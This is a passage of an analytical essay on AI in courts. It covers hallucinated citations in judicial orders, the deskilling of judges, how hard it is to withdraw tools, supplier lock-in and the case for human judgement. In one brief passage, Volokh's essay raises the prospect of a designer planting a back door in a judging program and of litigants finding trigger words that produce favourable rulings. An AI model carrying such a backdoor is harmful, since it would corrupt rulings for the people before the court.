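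The cases from 2026 are less well documented. In March, La Presse reported that a Quebec judge's decision referred to case law that did not exist. The judge may have used AI, but *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (The Canadian Press, 2026) does not treat this as established. In September, an Oklahoma judge acknowledged using ChatGPT for legal research in a ruling with two fictitious citations, according to a prosecutor's letter reported by Reuters (Geo News, 2026). If the account is right, the judge used the tool personally, rather than an intern or clerk.

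Two rulings from Georgia suggest that poor checking is a problem older than AI. In a murder case, a trial court denied the defendant a new trial in an order that cited at least five non-existent cases. The court apparently copied them from the prosecutor's draft, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026). The prosecutor said that someone had revised her draft, but the state's chief justice replied that the prosecutor's earlier brief cited the same cases. The Georgia Supreme Court barred her from appearing before it for six months, according to Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026). In June, a Georgia appeals court criticised another order that a party's lawyer had drafted. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*,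 notes that courts have long asked one side to write the order.

The Georgia judges could have made this mistake without using AI themselves. Before language models, a judge who signed a lawyer's draft without reading it usually left no trace, because the cases in it were real. An invented case shows that no one checked the citations. A rise in invented citations may therefore mean that more people are using AI, or that carelessness is easier to detect, even if judges are no more careless than before.

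A Quebec arbitration comes closer to showing that someone had stopped deciding. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker, not a judge, but the reasoning has the same form. Mondaq's *Delegating To AI* describes an award in a healthcare contract dispute in which every authority behind the arbitrator's own reasoning was invented or misattributed, and neither party had raised any of them. A Quebec court annulled the award because the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. This is strong evidence of deference, but the arbitrator may still have been able to decide the dispute himself.

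Only an unaided test, with enough time, could show whether such decision-makers have lost skill or are only rushing. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, points out that Quebec's new guidelines don't require judges to disclose their use of AI, so checking the citations remains the lawyers' job. Lawyers can catch an invented case by looking it up, but they have no similar way to tell when a judge has signed plausible reasons without thinking about them.

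### Law clerks and software

American judges have relied on law clerks for research and first drafts for generations, and they can still judge cases. If delegating this work to a clerk does no harm, delegating it to software may be harmless too. This is probably the best argument against premise 3.

Canadian law requires judges to decide cases themselves, but not to write all the text of their reasons. In the *Cojocaru* case, described by Lee, a trial judge copied large parts of the plaintiffs' submissions into his reasons almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not by itself invalidate a judgment. A challenger has to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently.

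But judges may have kept their office while relying on clerks without keeping their skills. A judge who hasn't written a first draft in thirty years may no longer be able to write a good one, and nobody will notice while she has clerks. By contrast, most of the UK Supreme Court justices in the focus groups said that they write their judgments themselves. One said that a judicial assistant may analyse the cases or prepare a chronology, but the justice still goes to the original documents. Researchers could compare the unaided work of judges from both traditions, though their training and caseloads also differ.

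Software also lacks some of the benefits of clerks. A clerk learns from the work and may later become a judge. The UK judges agreed that one purpose of having assistants is to give them opportunities. When a judge corrects a clerk's draft, she teaches the clerk and has to explain what is wrong with the draft.

Different clerks also tend to miss different precedents, so a lawyer in the case or an appeal judge's clerk will often find what the first clerk overlooked. Suppose each clerk misses an important precedent in 5% of cases, while a shared search tool misses one in only 3%. If everyone uses the more accurate tool, they may all miss the same ruling, and courts could stop applying it without ever overruling it.

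This advantage has limits. Judges can choose clerks who think as they do, and they can ask a language model for the best case against their own view. One UK judge thought AI might reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because the software has no information about which answer the judge expects. That reason doesn't apply when a judge decides first and then asks for a draft, because the request has to include the decision.

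The judge is formally responsible for the ruling whether a clerk or a program drafts it. Grassley told the Senate that it "ultimately doesn't matter" that one judge had blamed an intern and the other a clerk, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. Unlike a program, a clerk can explain where a sentence came from and warn the judge that an argument looks weak. She also has her own reasons to be careful, since she can lose her job over careless work. But Neals and Wingate both had staff of this kind, and the staff introduced the errors.

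The largest difference between a clerk and such a tool is probably scale. A clerk usually works for one judge and can write only so much. Learned Hand, a legal start-up, says that trial courts in ten American states and the Michigan Supreme Court use its tool, according to Wu's article. The courts with the most to gain are often those where judges have no team of clerks. These judges have been doing the research and drafting themselves, so they have the most practice to give up, and the history of clerks is a poor guide to what would happen to them.

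### Where future judges would learn

In countries that appoint experienced lawyers as judges, people learn much of what judging requires long before they join the bench. As junior lawyers and clerks, they search for cases, put facts in order and write drafts that someone more senior corrects. Rodriguez says his clerks would be "wasting" 30 minutes to an hour on a timeline that AI produces instantly. At that rate, a clerk who wrote five a week for 48 weeks would spend 120 to 240 hours a year on them. The first thirty timelines probably teach her to spot the date that decides a dispute, but the last thirty may teach her very little. A judge could have her do the early ones by hand and use software for the rest.

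Some newcomers may arrive without this practice. Judge Goddard, who uses AI for the first drafts of some orders, warns in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* that students now joining judges' offices belong to a generation that learned to write using generative AI. They may assume courts allow it. The intern in Neals's office used ChatGPT for legal research at the stage when students learn to do it.

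This would lead to never-skilling among judges only if nothing else taught them the same things. Law schools could make students write without AI, and law firms could have trainees draft an argument before seeing the software's version. Courts also train new judges. Artigliere, who teaches them, finds they learn best from practical exercises, but admits to being tempted to hand out the answers because time is short. Appointment committees need only a small share of lawyers, so they could look for those who had kept up their skills.

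But the committees would have to recognise them. A lawyer who starts work at 25 in 2026 might apply to become a judge in the late 2040s, after two decades of filing well-written briefs. If software drafted most of those briefs, they won't show whether she can find the weak step in an argument herself. The senior lawyers who corrected her early drafts by hand could have told the committee, but most of them will have retired.

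## Whether a court system can stop using a tool

By the late 2040s, a court might have nobody left who remembers working without software, but it could still switch the software off in an afternoon. Premise 4, that courts cannot withdraw the tools or correct them, is false if it means that withdrawal is impossible, but it may be true as a claim about the consequences of withdrawal. A court's decision to adopt a tool is irreversible to the extent that going back would leave the court worse off than if it had never adopted the tool. The court might spend more money, take longer to decide cases or make worse rulings.

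### What it costs to go back

Suppose 100 judges each decide 600 cases a year, or 60,000 in all. Their court adopts a tool that cuts the time per case by a third, so each judge can decide 900. Over the next ten years, filings grow to 90,000 a year, and the court keeps up without hiring anyone. If it then gives up the tool, it must find another 50 judges or leave 30,000 cases a year undecided.

The tool didn't cause all of that cost. If filings would have grown anyway, a court without the tool would have needed the same 50 judges, and would have been paying some of them for years. But the court now needs all 50 at once. Suppose it can recruit only ten a year. If it drops the tool immediately, it leaves 30,000 cases undecided in the first year, 24,000 in the second, and so on down to 6,000 in the fifth. The backlog is then 90,000 cases, a whole year's filings. The court could avoid this by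 phasing out the tool as the new judges arrived, but it would then be using the tool for five more years.

If judges have lost skill and can decide only 500 cases a year unaided, rather than the 600 assumed here, the court needs 180 judges. A court can also make withdrawal easier by employing more judges than it needs while the tool is running. With 120 judges, it would leave 18,000 cases a year undecided without the tool, instead of 30,000. A finance ministry may object to paying for 20 judges who seem spare.

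### The sentencing grid

Courts haven't used generative AI long enough to show whether they could give it up. The best long-run evidence comes from a decision tool that doesn't need a computer, the US Federal Sentencing Guidelines. Until the 1980s, federal judges could impose almost any sentence the statute allowed. In a 1974 study, judges read identical reports on the same defendant, and one gave him three years while another gave him twenty. Congress responded in 1984 by creating the US Sentencing Commission, whose Guidelines applied to crimes committed after 1 November 1987.

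A judge using the Guidelines first looks up the offence in a manual, which gives trespass a base level of 4 and kidnapping a base level of 32. She raises or lowers the level for facts such as the victim's age, the use of a gun or the defendant's acceptance of responsibility. She then adds up points for the defendant's earlier sentences, such as three for each prison term of more than thirteen months, and the total puts him in one of six criminal history categories. The 43 offence levels and six categories form a grid of 258 cells, each with a sentencing range in months. In an example from PolicyRisk, level 24 and category II give a range of 57 to 71 months. The top of a range exceeds the bottom by six months or 25%, whichever is greater.

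Until 2005, a judge had to sentence within the Guidelines range unless she found aggravating or mitigating circumstances, and she had to justify any departure to the appeal court. The Guidelines seem to have partly achieved Congress's aim of reducing disparity between judges. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) cites a study of 25 cities in which the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17% just before the Guidelines to 11% in the years after.

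In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial and made them advisory. Two rulings in December 2007 barred appeals courts from presuming that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable, and allowed judges to reject the range because they disagreed with the Commission's policy.

### What judges did after Booker

Ryan Scott, an American law professor, studied ten judges in Boston. According to Yang, Scott found that the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled after *Booker*. Some of the judges continued to sentence below the range in about 16% of cases, while others now did so in as many as 53%. But the sample was small, and Yang notes that several of Scott's models did not reach statistical significance.

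Yang linked more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009 to their sentencing judges, then compared judges in courthouses that assigned cases at random. Because these judges received similar cases, lasting differences between their sentences probably came from the judges themselves or from how prosecutors responded to them. Yang estimated that being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average (harsher than about five in six colleagues) added 2.6 months to a defendant's sentence in the early 2000s and 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings.

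*Booker* can't explain all of this increase. About half of it had already appeared between May 2003 and January 2005, when the PROTECT Act made it harder for judges to depart from the range. Prosecutors may have contributed too, because they can add a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence after they learn which judge has the case. In cases without such charges, the figure was 1.6 months in the early 2000s, 3.2 under the PROTECT Act and 3.3 after the 2007 rulings.

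Judges' use of their new freedom shows more clearly in how often they went below the range without a request from the government. Under the PROTECT Act, a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average was 3.2 percentage points more likely than the average judge to do this. The gap grew to 5.9 points after *Booker* and 7.4 after the 2007 rulings. Some judges therefore recovered their discretion within a few years, while others sentenced much as before. Defendants may not have gained from this, because their sentences came to depend more on which judge they drew, and Congress had created the grid to prevent that.

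Yang found no clear sign that judges appointed before 1987 quickly returned to their old habits after *Booker*, as would be expected if the grid had only interrupted those habits. From 2000 to 2009, these judges were about 2.7 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to sentence below the range, and the gap did not change by a statistically significant amount after *Booker*. However, Yang also cites a study that found judges from before the Guidelines departed from them more often.

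Judges appointed after *Booker* used their discretion more than earlier appointees. They were almost five percentage points more likely to go below the range without a request from the government, and 2.4 percentage points more likely to go above it. Yang suggests that the range is a weaker anchor for judges who never had to obey it. If so, a court may recover discretion more through new appointments than by freeing the judges it already has. But the new judges had served for less than five years when the data ended, and their sentences were not clearly longer or shorter on average.

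### Why judges stay close to the range

*Fifty Shades of Gray*, a *Yale Law Journal* article on white-collar sentencing, explains that a federal judge must still begin by calculating the range correctly. The judge therefore sees a number of months before choosing one, which is how anchoring usually starts. In *"Anchoring Effect" and "Blind Spot" Biases* (2014), Bennett, who was a federal trial judge, compares sentencing to rolling dice without realising it. He observes that sentence lengths hardly changed after judges regained their discretion, and attributes this mainly to anchoring. The Washington State Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes him on this in a review of research.

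Later averages also show no fall in sentences. According to *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* (2025), the average federal sentence was 47.9 months in 2003 and 52 months in 2023. The mix of crimes changed in that time, so the averages can't show how judges would have treated the same defendants.

Judges may also stay close to the range because an appeal court may presume that a sentence within it is reasonable, or because they think the range is right, which doesn't necessarily make them dependent on it. In a 2010 survey of federal trial judges, 75% said that advisory Guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the old mandatory ones. Baron-Evans and Kate Stith, in *Booker Rules* (2012), report that 8% wanted no guidelines at all.

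In fiscal year 2025, judges sentenced 51.5% of defendants within the guideline range, up from 42.4% two years earlier, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. This share depends partly on the mix of crimes, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that judges are returning to the guidelines. Immigration cases made up 38% of the total, and judges stayed within the range in 70% of them, compared with 29% of drug trafficking cases. Without immigration cases, the share within the range was about 40%.

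Not all of the remaining sentences show judges acting independently, because prosecutors often propose a lower sentence, for example to reward a defendant who helped them with another case. Judges went below the range without the prosecution proposing or agreeing to it in only about 19% of cases.

Judges in northern California sentenced 11.8% of defendants within the range, and those in western Texas 76.4%. Their caseloads probably explain part of this gap, because western Texas is on the Mexican border and has many immigration cases. But judges in the same city also differ. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges in 30 cities by how far their sentences were, on average, from the bottom of the range. The differences grew in most of those cities after *Booker*. The growth slowed after 2011, but the differences persisted,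 according to a summary on the blog Crimbrary.

### From the grid to software

*Booker* made the grid optional. A court that made its software optional might see a similar result, with some judges using their freedom at once and others carrying on as before. New appointees might do less to change practice than they did after *Booker*, because those judges had never had to sentence within a binding range, whereas a judge appointed in 2045 may have used drafting software since law school.

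The Guidelines also did little of a judge's work. She still had to read the report on the defendant, hear both sides and settle disputed facts, and the Guidelines added a calculation. If Congress had abolished them in 2005, the courts would probably not have needed more judges, whereas the court with 90,000 filings would need 50 more to do without its software. Judges kept practising most parts of sentencing under the Guidelines, which may have helped them when they regained their discretion. *Booker* is therefore good evidence that judges can recover discretion after eighteen years, but weak evidence that a court could give up a tool that reads files and writes drafts.

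### Kansas goes back to paper

Kansas courts had to work without software that saved them time. Before dawn on 12 October 2023, criminals linked to a Russian-based ransomware group broke into the state courts' computer systems. In *State of the Judiciary*, an address to the legislature, Chief Justice Luckert (2024) said that staff disconnected the systems to contain the attack and courts across the state returned to "old school methods". The courts refused to pay a ransom. They had working backups, but restoring the systems securely took longer than they had hoped.

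District courts in 104 counties switched to paper filings. Their information systems were offline until early January, and staff then had to enter the new cases and documents that had arrived on paper. Some clerks' offices shortened their opening hours to catch up, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Kansas district courts finish working through backlog*. Legal Newsline's *Kansas resumes electronic filing for appeals after cybersecurity incident* (2024) reports that the clerk's office for the appeal courts worked entirely on paper for eight months, until 17 June. Luckert told legislators that recovery would require at least $2.6 million in extra funding, according to an Associated Press story in The Independent (2024).

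Kansas could run its courts on paper for a few months, but much of the extra work was clerical, and the courts put it off until the software returned. If the state had given up the software permanently, clerks would not have had to copy the paper files into a computer, but the courts would have had to handle paper from then on. The software also helped the courts recover. About a dozen clerks from several districts worked through other districts' backlogs, which had not been possible before the state introduced its new case management system.

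The attack disabled systems for filing and records, so it didn't test whether judges could decide cases unaided. An outage in a court that relied on drafting software would test that. Kansas also had paper procedures, and some of its clerks had presumably used them before. Staff who had only worked with the software would have to learn the old procedures during an outage.

### Tools that people dropped or refused

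Giving up a risk assessment tool is usually much easier. In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail with a system based on risk assessments. The bail industry forced a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law. The courts had never stopped using cash bail, so they continued with it. The vote shows that refusing a tool is easy while the old system still works. Voters may not have objected to algorithms, since they were also choosing whether to keep cash bail.

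In 2013 Kentucky replaced its own risk tool, which judges were already using, with the Public Safety Assessment, the points system that Dane County later tested. Replacing a score is easier than doing without one, but some agencies have done without one. In 2019 Chicago's police dropped a list that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting.

A judge with a risk score still has to read the file and hold the hearing, so a court that drops the score doesn't need many more judges. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia came to use risk scores less over time, even though no one withdrew them. Premise 4 therefore looks weak for risk scores. These examples don't count against it for drafting tools, because a court that gives one up has to find people to do the writing.

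### Who controls the software

A court that can't afford to give up a tool is in a weak position to negotiate with its supplier. Suppose that working without the tool would require 50 extra judges, each costing $400,000 a year including staff. That would add $20 million a year to the court's costs, so a sole supplier could raise its annual price by almost that much before the court would save money by leaving. If a rival sold an equally good tool and switching cost $3 million, the supplier could gain little more than $3 million from higher prices before the court switched. The court would still depend on having a tool, but much less on that supplier.

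Whether a court can change supplier depends partly on who controls its data. If the company stores case files and judges' corrections in a format that only its own software can read, a rival has to start almost from nothing. A small supplier may also rent its language model from a larger company. The court then depends on a firm it has no contract with, and that firm could raise its prices or retire the model.

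The owner of a model may also refuse to let a court examine it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, with warnings about their limits. But the company that owned COMPAS treated the way it weighed the factors as a trade secret, so judges could not check how it had calculated a score.

Suppliers usually decide when to update their software, which makes it hard for a court to know how good its current version is. According to Wu, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both have contracts to provide AI tools to the US federal judiciary. A 2024 Stanford study found that the two companies' legal AI tools made mistakes on 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies told the Washington Post that their tools had improved significantly since then. If they have, the study no longer describes what judges are using. A good test result could also be out of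 date after an update, so a court that relied on one would not know how good the new version was unless it could keep the old version until it had tested the new one.

Courts can prevent some of these problems through contracts. They can insist on owning their data and receiving it in a standard format, on testing updates before judges use them, and on continued service while they move to another supplier. They have the most bargaining power before they come to rely on the tool. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's trial of Learned Hand's software lasts a year and covers only certain civil motions. If the court is dissatisfied at the end, it can probably stop using the software without hiring anyone, as long as it has not cut staff during the trial.

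A court could also run an open model, which anyone can download and use, on its own computers. The supplier then couldn't change or withdraw the court's copy. But the court would need people to maintain and protect it, and courts can find that hard to pay for. After the attack in Kansas, Luckert had to ask the legislature to fund new cybersecurity posts. A downloaded language model is also still very hard to understand. A judge can work out a defendant's Public Safety Assessment score by hand from nine factors, but she can't trace a drafted paragraph back through the model's billions of numbers.

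Public bodies can also develop the tools themselves, as the court in Zhuhai did with its drafting model. The Sentencing Guidelines are a much older example. A public commission writes them, and at least three of its seven voting members are judges. Anyone can read the manual, and no company can raise the price or suddenly change a sentencing range.

But public ownership did not make the Guidelines easy to correct. *Booker* left it to Congress to design a new system, but neither Congress nor the Commission made any major change to the Guidelines in the next twenty years, according to *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*. People who wanted more lenient sentencing avoided reform, largely because they feared it would bring back binding guidelines and longer sentences. In November 2025 the Commission reduced the sentencing procedure to two steps, set out in the Congressional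 Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026), but judges still begin by calculating the range.

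## Whether human judgement in law is worth protecting

Congress set up the sentencing grid because federal judges, left to their own judgement, treated similar defendants very differently. If software can make treatment more even, that may justify losing some of judges' skill and freedom. Premise 5, that the loss of agency matters, therefore depends on what human judgement is good for.

### How much judges disagree

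*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem. One of its examples is a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and the sentences two randomly chosen judges gave the same offender differed by 3.8 years on average.

Some judges were harsher overall than others, which the book calls level noise. Judges also differed in which offences they treated harshly, which the book calls pattern noise. One might be hard on fraud, for example, and another on robbery. Each kind of noise had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. Because the squares add (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²), the total standard deviation was about 3.4 years.

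Buckland's *AI, Judges and Judgement* gives a starker example from American asylum cases. One judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The two judges heard different people, but the applicants are unlikely to have differed that much.

Removing noise from sentencing doesn't necessarily make it fairer. Statisticians often measure error by its average square, which equals the square of the bias (the average error) plus the square of the noise (the standard deviation). Suppose the right sentence for a burglary is four years. Judges who average four years with a standard deviation of two have an error of 0² + 2² = 4. Software that always gives five years has an error of 1² + 0² = 1, so it scores better despite being wrong every time. But over 1,000 burglars, the software adds 1,000 years to the total prison time they deserve, while the judges' harsh and lenient sentences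 cancel out. A burglar with a harsh judge can also point to the lighter sentences others received, which he can't do if everyone gets five years.

Critics of human judges often cite a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The finding became famous as the "hungry judge" effect, but the cases were not heard in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account. Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that much of the pattern could arise if judges avoided starting long cases just before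 a break, because rulings in a prisoner's favour take longer than refusals. The study is weak evidence about hunger, but the case against human judges doesn't depend on it, since the judges in the 1981 study disagreed by years on identical files.

### What an algorithm might have done in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) gives the best-known estimate of what courts could gain from algorithms. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City and trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. In their simulation, the algorithm could reduce missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances.

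The difficulty is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a man with a clean record tells the judge that he is about to leave the country, and she jails him. An algorithm that sees only his record would release him, and a researcher who assumed that he would behave like other men with clean records would count that as a success.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose the two groups hear similar cases, but lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 90 released defendants, whose later behaviour is on record, and let the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail. If nine of the remaining 80 miss court, compared with 12 of the 80 whom the strict judges released, the algorithm has chosen better than the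 strict judges. This comparison uses only recorded outcomes, but it tests only the choice of which additional defendants to jail. The larger estimates also cover defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, so they still rely on an assumption about how those defendants would have behaved if released.

The estimates also assume that courts would follow the algorithm's recommendations, but judges in Kentucky and Virginia often did not. And the estimates concern a prediction that later events can confirm, unlike most judicial decisions.

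### Justice that comes late or not at all

A slow court is also unjust. Buckland notes that the Crown Courts of England and Wales, which try serious crimes, ended 2022 with more than 60,000 cases outstanding. Harvard Law School puts Brazil's backlog at an estimated 80 million cases. Some of the people in these cases are waiting in prison for a trial, and others will give up on money that someone owes them.

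The cost of human arbitration can keep people from getting a decision at all. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, claim that their AI arbitrator performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. They are selling the product, so the claim about quality needs independent testing. But the lower price alone would change who can afford to bring a case. A builder with an unpaid invoice for $30,000 would lose money on a $100,000 arbitration even if she won. Her choice is between the AI arbitrator and no decision, so it doesn't help her that a human arbitrator would have listened better.

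### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, an essay drafted in 2019, the American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that we should assess an AI judge by its results, not by how it reaches them. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average judges decide the same cases, and a panel of experts reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. It need not match the best judges, because no court can appoint only the best.

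Volokh would promote a program that passed much as a law firm promotes a junior lawyer. The firm checks everything she writes at first, but eventually makes her a partner and stops checking. The program would start by drafting opinions for judges to review, and would get the power to decide only if the judges almost never had to change its drafts. Volokh accepts that American courts would need constitutional amendments for this in most cases.

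Volokh answers philosophical objections the same way. Some critics say that a machine cannot really follow a rule, since it has no commitment to rules. Volokh imagines Judge Hal, a program that applies legal rules step by step, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of opinions and screens them against the precedents. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, he would choose Robby. The panel can also be told to look for compassionate judgments, which a machine may produce without being compassionate. Prejudice is easier to test for in a program than in a person, because testers can submit a case, make the program forget it, and submit it again with only the defendant's race changed.

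Volokh takes hacking more seriously. A designer could leave a back door in the program and sell access to it, or litigants might discover that certain words in a brief happen to trigger a favourable ruling.

Persuasion is a doubtful measure, however, because a good enough advocate can make a weak case persuasive. Volokh's program would work out the most persuasive argument for each possible result, then choose the result with the best one. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that language models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber got, on average, 72% of the facts right but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. Even so, the examiners thought the best models' answers could look professionally drafted to a non-expert. Newer models may reason better, but a test of persuasiveness would still need a panel able to tell good reasoning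 from good prose.

Volokh suggests that retired judges could serve on such panels. They would be well qualified if they had spent their careers deciding cases themselves. If judges lost that skill by relying on software, as premise 3 predicts, later panels might be unable to tell whether a new version of the program was better or worse than the old one. So even a court that cares only about results has a reason to keep some people who can decide cases without software.

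### Machines that follow the law and judges who do not

Experiments by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, give some idea of how programs and judges differ. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the file made the defendant seem sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the sympathetic details did not. When Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to make the model decide more like a human judge, it still ignored the sympathetic details.

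By contrast, the precedent had no detectable effect on the 31 US federal judges who had earlier taken part in the same experiment, while the rates at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*). However, Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so the judges may have had a legitimate legal reason for giving it little weight.

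In a second experiment, published in 2026 as *Silicon Formalism*, participants had to decide which state's law governed a car accident. Some were given a fairly clear rule, and others a looser standard about which state had the most significant relationship to the dispute. The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, followed the law every time. According to the University of Chicago's account of Posner's April 2026 lecture, human judges given the same problem reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made legal or factual errors.

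Sympathy doesn't explain those errors. The judges' results came from Klerman and Spamann (2022, *Law Matters*), who gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide the accident case. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023, *Law Matters*), they report some bias towards plaintiffs instead. Human judges were therefore less predictable than the models in both experiments, but only the smaller experiment suggests that sympathy was the cause.

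The models' consistency also has limits. Harvard Law School describes research by Carissa Chen, a doctoral student who sent commercial language models more than 800,000 queries about the ordinary meaning of legal words. Their answers to the same question, such as whether a tomato is a vegetable, could change within months or after an irrelevant remark about red being the best colour. A model may apply a clear rule perfectly and still interpret a vague word inconsistently, and two people with identical disputes could get different rulings because the supplier updated the software between their cases.

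Even when the answers are stable, they may lean in one direction. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared the answers of 26 language models and 500 people on 25 matters that the law judges by what is reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's but varied less, and tended to be more favourable to governments and corporations. In the terms used in *Noise*, the models were less noisy than people and possibly more biased. Patel and colleagues regard these results as preliminary.

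### Why consistency may be a weakness

Posner doesn't conclude that courts should appoint models as judges. Law students who took part in the war crimes experiment decided much as GPT-4o did, and Posner asked the lecture audience whether they would want law students as judges. Posner argues that experienced judges have learned something that students haven't, including when applying the rules strictly would do harm. Models learn law mainly from published opinions, which present each decision as the product of legal rules. Posner calls this the "official story" and thinks it leaves out much of what influences judges' decisions.

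The comparison with students works only if the judges' departures from the law are part of what makes them better than students. Judges might be better at managing a trial or assessing witnesses and still have picked up the habit of favouring people they like. In the war crimes case, the defendant's sympathetic features were legally irrelevant, and few people would call it wise to decide the appeal on that basis.

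A better test would use cases in which law and justice clearly conflict. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran six experiments of this kind, comparing three language models with laypeople and legal professionals across about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. This supports Posner better than the comparison with students does, because it shows that the models fail to weigh reasons against each other, which judgement requires. The three models were already old by late 2026, and the result does not prove that later ones will share the fault.

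A rigid judge may be better than a flexible one. A tenant who knows the rule can plan around it, but she has to guess if the outcome depends on the judge's sense of justice. Flexibility also favours people whom judges easily sympathise with.

### The case for a human decision

The argument for keeping people in charge of legal decisions has to explain why better results might not be enough. Its premises can be set out like this:

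1. A person who judges others should be subject to the same law and the same kind of judgement.
2. A person who judges others owes them reasons, and must answer for those reasons.
3. Some cases call for mercy or for a change in the law, which existing rules don't supply.
4. If machines take over deciding, courts will come to value only the kind of justice that machines can provide.
5. So people should make at least some legal decisions, even where a machine would be right more often.

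The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defended the first premise in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a liberal democracy, those who judge should themselves be vulnerable to judgment. A judge who sentences a drunk driver could later be arrested for the same offence. She may be more careful because she can imagine being in his place, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this role-reversibility also matters in itself, as a form of equality between citizens. A program can't go to prison, so it never shares the position of the people it sentences, however well it sentences them.

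Critics can reply that many judges will realistically never be tried for burglary or evicted for unpaid rent, but role-reversibility requires only that judges have no exemption, not that they face equal risk. A stronger reply is that the officials who approve a sentencing program are subject to it too. If a legislator can be sentenced by the program she voted for, citizens may still be governing each other as equals. That keeps some of the equality, but no person decides this particular driver's case, and the two sides disagree about whether that matters.

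The claim that only people can fulfil the duty to give reasons is harder to defend. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, notes that European human rights law derives a right to a reasoned judgment from the right to a fair trial. Posner objects that an AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but the same is true of people. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the defendant's characteristics affected the judges' decisions and the precedent had no detectable effect, yet the judges discussed the precedent in their written reasons and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Volokh concludes that we should ask any judge, human or AI, for reasons that support the result, rather than expect a true account of what caused it.

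Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) rejects that conclusion in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, arguing that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good human judge would decide, because its prediction would come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. A judge who rationalises is at least failing at something she is trying to do, and colleagues or an appeal court can hold her to it. Posner said in the lecture that when a case is very close, a person should "flip the coin so we can argue about it". Arguing with a judge's decision may change how she decides the next case, whereas people who object to a program's decision would have to argue with whoever maintains it, who may know nothing about the case.

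Mercy means treating someone less harshly than the law would justify. Volokh would have the panel check whether a program is lenient in the right cases. But if the program cuts sentences for everyone who meets certain conditions, it is arguably applying a second, gentler rule. The retired British judge Lord Sumption thinks moral and emotional responses are part of judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026). A merciful judge responds to the person in front of her and takes responsibility for treating him leniently. But judges may be more sympathetic to some groups than to others, as Virginia's judges seem to have been to white defendants. Someone who values mercy has to either accept some of this inequality or limit mercy with rules until little of it remains.

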